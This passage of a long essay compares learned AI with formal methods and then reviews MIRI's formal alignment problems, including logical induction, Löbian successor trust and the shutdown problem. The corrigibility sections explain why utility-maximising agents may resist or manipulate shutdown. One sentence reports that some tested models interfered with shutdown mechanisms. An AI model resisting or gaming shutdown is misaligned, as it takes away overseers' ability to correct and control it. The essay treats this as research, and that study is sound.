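Chomsky has also argued that a system able to learn impossible languages, those with rules no human language has, can't explain why human languages are as they are. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), from researchers at Dartmouth College, reports that small models such as GPT-2 depend heavily on grammatical structure, whereas models with billions of parameters rely more on meaning and can master impossible languages. The researchers see this as a challenge to theories that put syntax first. But if people can't learn such languages, progress in engineering may have strengthened Chomsky's argument, because the models that use language best may be the least informative about how people learn it.

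## What learning put in place of a formal solution, and what it depended on

The logicians who studied actions, everyday knowledge and grammar wanted to specify what counts as a correct answer and then prove that a program gives it. The builders of learned systems instead collected examples of correct answers, and in place of a proof they relied on the system's score on examples held out of training. The score is an average, so it hardly reflects the inputs on which the system does worst.

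### Minimising an average

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, set out the mathematics of this method in order to criticise it. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, training looks for parameters that make the following number small:

L̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ), summed over i = 1 to n

Here θ stands for all the system's parameters, and n is the number of examples. Each example is an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ, such as a sentence and its tree, or a piece of text and the word that comes next. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the system's answer is. If it is simply 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, L̂ is the error rate on the sample. What the builders really want is a low average-case error, which also counts the inputs that nobody collected:

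L(θ) = E[ℓ(x, y, θ)], for (x, y) drawn from the distribution D

If someone fixes a system's parameters before drawing the sample, its error rate on the sample will probably be close to its true error rate, and the typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. For a system with a true error rate of 5 per cent, a test on 10,000 new examples is typically off by about 0.2 of a percentage point. Halving that gap takes 40,000 examples.

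But training chooses the parameters by looking at the sample, so a low loss on the training examples proves little about performance on new ones. *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning*, a review essay, describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained neural networks on randomly labelled images. The networks reached zero training error. Since the labels contained no pattern, the networks must have memorised them, and they could only guess on new images. With real labels, similar networks do well on new images too. One suggested explanation is that the training procedure favours simple patterns when the data contain any. The formula for L̂ doesn't guarantee this, so builders need to test on held-out data.

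Neither formula contains a description of the task. The right answer is whatever the examples give, including the annotators' mistakes. Rare inputs barely affect the error rate. Always failing on an input that comes up once in a million times adds only 0.000001 to it, however much harm the failure does, unless somebody has built the harm into ℓ. Both formulas also assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples, which György and colleagues say is rarely true.

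György and colleagues would like researchers to minimise worst-case error instead of average error, which is the same as asking for a low average under every possible distribution. If the system fails on even one input, its error rate is 1 under the distribution that always produces that input. A good average on several benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the next one. György and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks solved new reasoning problems perfectly when the problems came from the training distribution, but did no better than chance when the researchers generated them differently.

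They accept that nobody can demand success on all inputs for every task. Deduction and arithmetic have rules that determine the right answer to every well-formed question. In image or speech recognition, only the data define what is right, so success on all inputs isn't a reasonable goal. Common sense and parsing newspapers are mostly like image recognition. When builders settled for good average performance on these tasks, they gave up a guarantee that nobody knew how to state.

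### Five conditions for a good average to be enough

The first condition is a large supply of examples. The Brown Corpus, an early collection of English text, has a million words. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*). These pages were full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and nobody had annotated them. Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to use the plentiful unannotated data instead of hoping for annotations that didn't exist. A language model can learn from such text because the right answer at each point is the next word. People had written the text for their own purposes, so the examples cost very little.

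Learning also needs a fast way to recognise a right answer, because training computes the loss millions of times. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. By easy to check, he means that people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. Diets are his example of something hard to check, because anyone can propose one quickly but finding out whether it works takes years. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But he also observes that a benchmark rarely becomes popular unless it is easy to check, so this record contains few of the tasks on which his law would predict failure.

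The third condition is that the test inputs resemble those in use, since the average is only valid for the distribution it came from.

Errors must also be tolerable and roughly independent. The average error rate is the same whether a hundred small mistakes are spread over a year or all happen in one afternoon. Independence also determines whether combining several systems' answers helps. If three systems each get 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than one system alone. Copies of one trained model have identical parameters, so they tend to fail on the same questions.

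The last condition is that researchers can keep trying. They train a system, find out where it fails, add data and train again. György and colleagues see this cycle as a sign that developers want more than good average performance, while Wei thinks quick iteration explains why AI has progressed so much faster on digital tasks than on physical ones. The cycle works only if somebody notices the failures and none of them does lasting damage.

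The three cases meet these conditions to different degrees. The table covers the wide version of the frame problem, which is about relevance, because logicians solved the narrow version without learning.

| Condition | Frame problem (relevance) | Common sense | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful examples | Many stories and instructions, but few records of what an action left unchanged | Vast amounts of text, though people seldom state the obvious | A million hand-parsed words, plus unlimited ordinary text |
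| Cheap check of an answer | Yes in worlds of blocks and crates; no for what was relevant in daily life | People can judge at a glance, but their time costs money | Yes, by comparison with the annotators' tree |
| Test inputs like those in use | Poor: tests list the candidate facts | Doubtful: pronoun puzzles are unlike everyday requests | Good for newspapers, worse for other text |
| Tolerable, independent errors | Tolerable in conversation; in a long plan, one wrong state spoils the next | Mostly tolerable; many models shared the car-wash error | Mostly tolerable; one error often spoils several phrases |
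| Unlimited retries | Yes in text and simulation, not always for a robot | Yes in conversation | Yes |

Parsing comes closest to meeting all five, and it's also the case with the most prior formal work. The relevance problem meets the fewest. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a theorem-based reason to expect trouble there. An agent can generalise to a wide range of tasks only as far as it has learned how its environment works, and the real world is too open and unpredictable to learn completely.

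These conditions explain why good average performance was enough, but learning doesn't strictly require them. A system trained on varied enough text can handle some requests unlike any in its training data, so abundant, varied data can partly make up for a mismatch between training and use.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. His widely read essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that AI researchers had made the same mistake for seventy years. In his account, researchers work as if their computers will never get faster, so they try to improve their programs by building in what people know. This helps at first, but later it stops helping and even gets in the way. Then someone overtakes them with search or learning, general methods that can use far more computation.

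Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features such as edges with neural networks. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only the methods a system needs to discover them.

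The lesson of Sutton's essay concerns knowledge about how to do a task, and a system may still need someone to state what the task is. People sometimes cite the essay as showing that exact statements don't matter, but its examples don't support this. Chess and Go have exact rules and an exact definition of winning, and the programs that searched millions of positions depended on both. Speech and vision are closer to parsing, because nobody could write down the right answer in general.

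Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that the human effort had only moved elsewhere. People had designed the image-recognition networks of the time so that they could recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also chose the training procedure and used labels to specify what the system should learn. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out of the account. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error because they know that stop signs are red. Brooks thought that tens of millions of images were too few for a network to learn how colours look in different light.

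The parsers support Brooks's view of where the effort went, since their annotators had in effect written a grammar as a list of examples. The evidence since 2019 favours Sutton's view of what people must build in. By 2021, researchers had trained image networks with much less of the structure that Brooks thought essential, and these did at least as well as networks that had it when the training set was large enough.

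Later writers have mostly narrowed the lesson instead of rejecting it. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) distinguishes it from the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" and argues that scale is necessary but not sufficient. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes researchers' knowledge of a subject from a program's focus on it. Researchers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program still benefits from working only on proteins.

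Hand-written help still makes a difference to recent models. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a small extra procedure called stop-and-report. Its average score rose on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and on a maze test, while its Terminal-Bench results changed little, with some rising and others falling. This is compatible with Sutton's view, since he expects built-in knowledge to help in the short run. The same group had earlier found that using a more capable model often made a bigger difference than changing the agent's design.

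### Satisfiability: getting past a barrier by search

Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, shows another way past a formal barrier. It has been central to computer science since Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that it is NP-complete (Vardi, 2014). The problem is stated exactly, so the only obstacle is computation. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that programs called solvers now routinely handle formulas from chip design and software analysis that have millions of variables.

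Most solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver gives a variable a value, works out which other values this forces, and continues until it succeeds or reaches a contradiction. When it reaches one, it finds the choices responsible and adds a new condition to the formula that rules them out. Suppose a formula contains these three conditions among many others:

- not A, or B
- not A, or C
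- not B, or not C

The solver has already guessed values for twenty unrelated variables when it makes A true. The first two conditions then force B and C to be true, which breaks the third. An older solver would make A false, but after changing one of its earlier guesses it might try A again and reach the same contradiction, up to 2²⁰ times (about a million). A CDCL solver finds that the contradiction doesn't depend on the twenty guesses, adds the condition "not A", and never makes A true again. This "learning" happens within a single formula and doesn't involve fitting parameters to examples.

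Nobody can fully explain why this works so well. Solvers tend to be faster on formulas made of loosely connected clusters of variables, but *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that solving such formulas is still NP-hard in the worst case. Singh and colleagues review several other explanations and find that each fails on some practical formulas or provides no guarantee. They propose that a solver can work through certain formulas in chunks, carrying forward only a short summary of what it has established. They prove that this makes a class of formulas, including some that check whether a circuit adds numbers correctly, easy for an idealised solver. They also prove that no program can decide in general which families of formulas have short proofs, so a complete explanation may be out of reach.

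Engineers therefore rely on solvers because of their record, much as people rely on language models, but a solver's answers can also be checked. If a solver finds values that make the formula true, anyone can check them quickly. If it reports that no such values exist, it can also produce a proof, which a separate and much simpler program checks. In 2016 a solver proved that every way of coloring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives all three numbers in some equation a² + b² = c² the same color. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, far too much for a person to read, but a program could still check it. Solvers still work from an exact statement of the problem and can still prove their answers. They lack only a guarantee of finishing quickly. On a bad input a solver runs out of time, which people can see, whereas a language model may give a fluent wrong answer.

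The history of these solvers also only partly fits Sutton's account. The solvers use search, as he recommends. But when researchers ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on twenty-year-old computers, they found that better algorithms had improved performance more than faster hardware had.

### Which cases people remember

Parsing, translation and chess are often cited because they ended in success. Anyone who looks only at problems that learning solved will conclude that learning can solve problems that resist formal treatment. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) finds that the debate about scale and built-in structure has consisted mostly of assertion and isolated demonstrations, and describes Sutton's argument as a historical one. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong accepts Sutton's history but asks which problems it holds for.

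Steffen Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that the lesson holds where the rules are stable and data plentiful, as in games and protein folding, but not in medicine or finance, where the rules keep changing. He scored 15 fields on the stability and quality of their data, and in 13 of them the score correctly predicted whether complex or simple models did better. His selection of fields has its own bias, because he considered only high-stakes fields where someone had tested models under distribution shift. He acknowledges that it leaves out language modelling, where complex models clearly do better.

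Lukas's hospital example is also weaker than he suggests. He trained a neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die, and measured how often it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. The figure was 95 per cent on the training data but 76 per cent on later patients. A simple formula based on measurements chosen by experts stayed between about 72 and 74 per cent throughout. Lukas judges the formula better because its score changed less, but the network was still slightly more accurate on the later patients. Part of the network's drop may also have come from memorising the training data rather than from any change in the hospital.

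The usual stories also leave out cases in which formal methods kept their place. Cryptographers define security exactly, for example by requiring that no attacker with realistic computing power can tell which of two messages was encrypted, except by luck. They then prove that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. That belief is unproved, so the guarantee is conditional. Good average performance on typical inputs would not be enough here, because attackers choose the inputs and need only one that works. Satisfiability solvers, which do well on formulas from chip design, do poorly on many from cryptography, where designers try to leave no structure to exploit.

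Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a machine, also have an exact task, because the output must behave as the original program prescribes. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it does this. In 2011 another group reported testing compilers with randomly generated programs and finding more than 325 bugs. Every compiler the group tested sometimes produced wrong code, but after six years of computing time the group could find no such error in the then-current version of CompCert. The errors it had found in CompCert earlier were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

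Operating systems are harder because they are large and do many things. In 2009 a group in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof took around twenty person-years. It assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly.

Aircraft makers still rely mainly on written requirements, reviews and tests, but they use proofs for some properties. In 2003 a program called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 would never divide by zero or produce a number too large for the computer to store. Such an error could affect every computer running the same software at once, so a spare computer with that software wouldn't help.

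In all these fields, people could write down what they wanted, at least for the properties that mattered most. They worked with things people had made, such as programming languages and processors, whose rules are known because somebody decided them. The proofs also covered fairly small pieces of software. And a single failure could do great harm, either because an attacker would find it and use it repeatedly or because it could bring down a plane. Learning had little to offer where people could already write down what they wanted, and good average performance was not enough when a single failure mattered so much.

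Even when the specification is the same, the need for a proof depends on how much harm a failure would do. Most programmers use ordinary compilers that nobody has proved correct, because those compilers produce faster code and an occasional bug is tolerable. CompCert, a formally verified compiler, is mainly of interest to makers of aircraft and similar equipment.

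## The alignment problems MIRI tried to formalise

Cryptographers and compiler writers could prove that their programs worked because they could first write down what the programs should do. MIRI's researchers hoped for something similar with advanced agents, and they stated several problems precisely enough to prove theorems about them. These included how an agent should judge mathematical claims it hasn't proved, how it could trust a more capable successor, and how to build an agent that lets people switch it off.

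### Logical uncertainty

Probability theory deals well with uncertainty about things a person has to observe, such as how a coin landed, but not with uncertainty about things they could calculate given enough time, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. That is then a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Only a reasoner who already knew all of mathematics could obey the law. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this difficulty by 1950.

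An agent that reasons about computer programs, including its own, constantly faces this kind of uncertainty because it can't run them all. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes treating the agent's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 per cent. Each day the agent posts its prices and must buy and sell at them, while a slow theorem prover keeps publishing theorems. A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

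Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day t, the trader has risked at most 50t cents by then. After that, every new share costs 50 cents and is certain to pay a dollar, so the profit grows without limit.

For the general definition, write Tₙ for the trader's orders on day n, including the cash it pays or receives. A world W is a way of making sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if the values

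W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every such world W

have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Traders can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for five dollars in total. If the prover proves that at least one of φ and ψ is true, the shares are worth at least ten dollars, even if nobody finds out which.

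Garrabrant's group proved that a computable procedure can meet the criterion. The procedure combines a list of all the efficient traders into one trader, giving less money to those further down the list, and then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices might not exist if traders could switch abruptly between buying and selling. For example, a trader that buys the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents, and sells it otherwise, makes a profit at any price. The researchers therefore required each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

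The criterion implies much of what one would want from a good reasoner. Prices converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high for ever. If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems that are hard to prove, the agent learns to give them probabilities near 1 long before the prover reaches them. It learns to give each distant digit of π a 10 per cent chance of being a 7 if nobody can efficiently predict the digits. The agent also has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

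The procedure is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as having "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds", and they give no definite running time because that depends on the order in which the procedure lists the traders. They also proved that a faster version would still have uncomputable convergence bounds. If someone could compute, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar, then a program could tell theorems from other sentences, because the prices of other sentences settle below a dollar. Church and Turing showed that no program can do this.

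Users also can't direct the procedure to work on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it doesn't guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a proved theorem were false. An agent in the five-and-ten puzzle needs such answers because it has to evaluate an action that it can prove it won't take.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, called the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical" and compared it with Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction. That theory had inspired practical methods that combine many predictors. The formal work did make progress in 2016, when it produced a promising statement of a problem that had lacked an adequate one. The remaining obstacle was mostly computation.

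Language models also attach probabilities to mathematical answers, and their builders didn't need logical induction to make them do so. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 70 per cent of the answers a model gives with 70 per cent confidence should be right. Learning to predict the next word encourages calibration, because the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies. In 2022 Stephanie Lin and two colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, and it stayed moderately well calibrated on types of problem it hadn't been trained on.

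Later results are less encouraging. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a broad multiple-choice exam after its first stage of training, but less so after the further training that turned it into a product. In early 2025, researchers put very hard questions, about two-fifths of them mathematical, to the leading models of the time. The models got most of them wrong, typically with high stated confidence. These results cover other subjects as well as mathematics, and they are too old to show how well calibrated models are in late 2026. Calibration also matters less when a model writes its proof in a formal language, because a simple program can then check the proof.

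### Trusting a successor

An agent that can improve itself has to decide whether a new version is safe to run. If the new version is more intelligent, the agent can't foresee exactly what that version will do, so it has to trust the new version's reasoning in general. MIRI's *New report* (2015) called this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't predict what characters much cleverer than himself would do.

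A cautious agent might create a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor would follow the same rule, and so would every later version. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes such a sequence of agents, taken from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 prevents even the first agent from completing the proof it needs.

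Let T be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ expresses trust in T about φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself about a statement unless it "already knows the answer". The proof assumes that T proves □φ → φ and uses a self-referential sentence L, which amounts to "if T proves L, then φ".

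1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ", since that is what L amounts to.
2. T can also confirm that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Steps 1 and 2 together give φ. So if T proves L, T proves φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. By assumption T proves □φ → φ. Putting this together with step 3, T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is L. So T proves L, and by step 2 it proves φ.

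Suppose an agent M₁ is considering a successor M₂, and both reason in T. M₂ will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.

1. M₁ can read M₂'s program, so it can prove that if M₂ does b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. M₁ needs to prove that if M₂ does b, then b is safe.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every action b that M₂ might take.
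4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this about b only if T already proves that b is safe.

M₁ would therefore have to check every possible action of M₂ in advance, but it was building M₂ because it couldn't do that. T also can't prove that an unsafe action is safe unless T is unreliable. So M₁ can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, and for the same reason it can't approve its own future self.

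One workaround is to give M₁ a stronger system, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. M₁ can then trust a successor that uses plain T. But each successor can trust only one that uses a weaker system than its own, so a chain that starts with a hundred extra axioms runs out after a hundred generations. Limiting an agent's computing power doesn't remove the obstacle either. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

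Other researchers have limited what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which could mean limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. MIRI researchers also studied agents with access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that reveals the output of any computation, including the agent's own. As *Seeking Collaborators* observes, it's easy to trust another agent if you can foresee everything it will do, so studying such agents leaves the original problem unsolved.

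A different approach, which has produced partial results, is to weaken the demand for proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include sentences about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a procedure that estimates quantities from arguments short of proof and revises its estimates when given a new argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a procedure, so the procedure might be able to trust itself. Logical inductors also trust their future beliefs in most cases.

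This problem lacks an adequate statement. Löb's theorem rules out the obvious definition of justified trust, and researchers haven't agreed on a replacement.

Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle for a developer who tests successors. Suppose a company runs a new model on 10,000 tasks and finds five serious errors. It concludes that the error rate on such tasks is probably about 0.05 per cent, and it releases the model if that is low enough. It never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. It does have to assume that the tests resemble the model's later work. That assumption may be false, but Löb's theorem has no bearing on it.

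AI systems already help build their successors. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) lists language models that revise their own outputs, train on data they generated, and rewrite the software that turns them into agents. It also describes systems such as AlphaEvolve, which discover algorithms that developers then use to build AI. People or programs generally keep a change because it does better on some measure, without requiring a proof.

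MIRI's researchers wanted more than this because small risks add up. If each self-modification has one chance in a million of damaging the agent's goals, and the risks are independent, then a thousand modifications have about a 0.1 per cent chance of doing damage, but a billion are practically certain to do some. No feasible number of tests could show that the risk per modification is low enough to make a billion modifications safe. The argument depends on a very long series of modifications that nobody reviews along the way. A company that stops to test each new model can correct some of the damage before it builds the next.

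### Shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and studies shutdown as the simplest case. The paper assumes an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Almost any such agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can usually get a higher number by continuing to run. This is a problem only if the agent is capable enough to act on that reason, such as by disabling the shutdown button or deceiving the people who might press it.

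The researchers had no plans to fit real agents with such buttons. They wanted a small model in which to study correction in general, and listed five requirements for the agent's utility function:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds new agents only if they obey the button too.
5. In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

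Soares's group rejected some simple remedies, such as penalizing the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. The agent would then look for ways to influence people that its definition of deception doesn't cover, and the group thought it unwise to build a machine that conducts such a search, even if the search fails. They compared this remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil.

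Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent will accept shutdown if it is uncertain about a person's utility function. However, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, their agent must already be trying to maximise that person's utility, and how to make it do so is an unsolved problem. If its makers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction instead, it may investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who wants it to stop drugging them.

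#### The indifference formula

Write U_N for the normal utility function and U_S for one that rewards shutting down. The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. It works only if shutting down is worth exactly the right amount. Suppose the agent can leave the button alone, obstruct it, or provoke people into pressing it, with these invented figures:

| Action | Chance of a press | U_N if nobody presses | Expected value if shutdown is worth 2 | Expected value if shutdown is worth 20 | Expected value with indifference |
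|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 6.00 | 15.00 | 10 |
| Obstruct the button | 1% | 9 | 8.93 | 9.11 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 99% | 9 | 2.07 | 19.89 | 9 |

If shutdown is worth 2, the agent does best by obstructing the button. If it is worth 20, the agent does best by provoking a press, and it might do something alarming in order to get one. The last column uses a method called utility indifference, a variation on an idea of the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, who was one of the paper's authors. It adds a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

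U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Suppose shutdown is worth 2. If the agent leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press gives it 2 + 8 = 10, the same as it would expect without a press. If it obstructs the button, f is 9 − 2 = 7, and it gets 9 either way. Because the chance of a press no longer affects the total, the agent won't give up any utility to change it. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds for every action, and that the agent shuts down after a press.

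#### Why it fell short

The formula fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is running a building site and has to write the software for its cranes. Making the cranes stop when the button is pressed reduces normal utility by 0.1. If the agent leaves this feature out, the cranes will keep running after a press, an outcome with a U_S of −1,000. The correction then becomes 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so a press is still worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. Writing the safer software would be worth only 9.9. The agent therefore leaves the feature out, and would do so however small the reduction in utility and however bad the result of a press.

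The third requirement fails because the agent can raise its expected utility by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the formula assigns the same value after a press. This makes the plan worth 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent without such an arm could commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it.

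Soares's group thought that another way of calculating expected values might solve the coin problem. They considered the crane problem harder, because requiring the agent to protect its shutdown behaviour conflicts with requiring it to otherwise pursue its normal goal. It's unclear how much time and money the agent should spend on making sure that it can be switched off, or what shutting down means when it has a half-finished building. Stopping the cranes at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything might keep part of the agent running for days.

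#### Later results

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about the shutdown problem. They show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. Such impossibility results are useful because each one identifies conditions that a designer could drop. Thornley has proposed training agents that have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time.

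Other results are more positive. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference secures a weak form of obedience if several conditions hold. The main condition is that an indifferent agent leaves people watchful and still able to shut down both it and any agents it has built. That assumes much of what Soares's group wanted to achieve, and *Human Control* acknowledges that the agent may still build successors that can't be corrected. *Corrigibility Transformation* goes further by modifying any given goal to meet all the requirements except the one about new agents, and it offers an extension for that one. A developer would still need a way to train a model to have the modified goal.

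Researchers are also still revising the requirements, and eleven years after the original paper the problem has no agreed statement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires agents not to resist shutdown requests in certain circumstances, but not in all, because different behaviour may be desirable in others. It also drops the rule against agents causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

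Developers of language models haven't needed a formal solution to the shutdown problem so far. They don't write a utility function for the finished model, and they stop it by ending the program that runs it. In tests, trained models usually comply when told to shut down, but some have interfered with the shutdown mechanism, occasionally after being explicitly told to allow shutdown.

### What MIRI concluded

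MIRI was modest about its methods in its early papers. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their framework would probably "look nothing like" the one in which researchers eventually describe corrigible reasoning. Soares's later verdict, "largely failed", applied only to the project begun in 2017. MIRI's December 2020 newsletter was milder, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected" and a search for new approaches. MIRI (2020) also named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism as the public work from that year it found most interesting. Both were formal theories in the style of agent foundations.

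MIRI became more pessimistic about the field as a whole. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress on alignment "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", and said it would now concentrate on informing policymakers and the public. An employee who defended the organisation in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee said many of the team's ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, and added that this was a personal opinion. MIRI's complaint is mainly about speed, and it doesn't settle whether alignment requires solving the formal problems.

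### Which problems resemble the older ones

Of MIRI's problems, logical uncertainty is the most similar to parsing and common sense. People have written a great deal of mathematics, programs can check many of the answers, a wrong guess usually does little harm, and researchers can try again as often as they like. Learned systems now do much of the mathematical reasoning that a logical inductor could do only in theory. Their stated confidence may be unreliable, but that is tolerable when a program can check the proof.

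Successor trust is more like the case of Gold's theorem about learning a language. Löb's theorem is correct, but it applies to agents that demand proof, and developers rely on tests instead. Testing will remain good enough only if the tests of a new model resemble its later work and somebody finds any serious flaw before the model helps to build the next one. Parsing met these conditions easily, but both are in doubt when a successor is much more capable than its testers.

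Of these problems, the shutdown problem is the least like the cases where learning succeeded. It resembles the narrow frame problem before Reiter's solution in one way, which is that each repair produced a new fault. Learning can probably make a model comply with shutdown in the situations its developers think to test. If they can stop the model by other means, they can also find the exceptions and retrain it. But Soares's group was concerned with an agent capable enough to prevent its own shutdown. Developers can't safely collect many examples of that situation, and after one real failure they may be unable to retrain the agent.

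## The argument that learning will get past these problems too

While MIRI was developing its formal theories, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers should leave most of the same problems to learning. He made the argument in a comment on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published explanations of alignment problems. Christiano wrote the comment by 16 March 2016, when Yudkowsky replied, about three years before Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*.

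### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Suppose a user tells an AI system to paint all the cars pink. If the system maximises the number of pink cars, it may paint the neighbours' cars too, and its designers would have to define exactly which side effects it must avoid. Christiano wanted the system to treat the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. People would reject plans with large side effects, and the system would learn from these rejections, so nobody would have to define a side effect.

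He thought this would also make vague philosophical problems precise, because each would become a question of whether a system earns more reward in some training environment. Future researchers will have better learning methods, so he advised people to look now for the problems that learning can't solve and to postpone the rest. He also wrote that the "historical track record for hand-coding vs. learning is not good", and it seemed to him that AI systems should learn even probabilistic reasoning for themselves. He and Yudkowsky expected different problems to be hard for learning, but he hoped they could agree that this was an empirical question.

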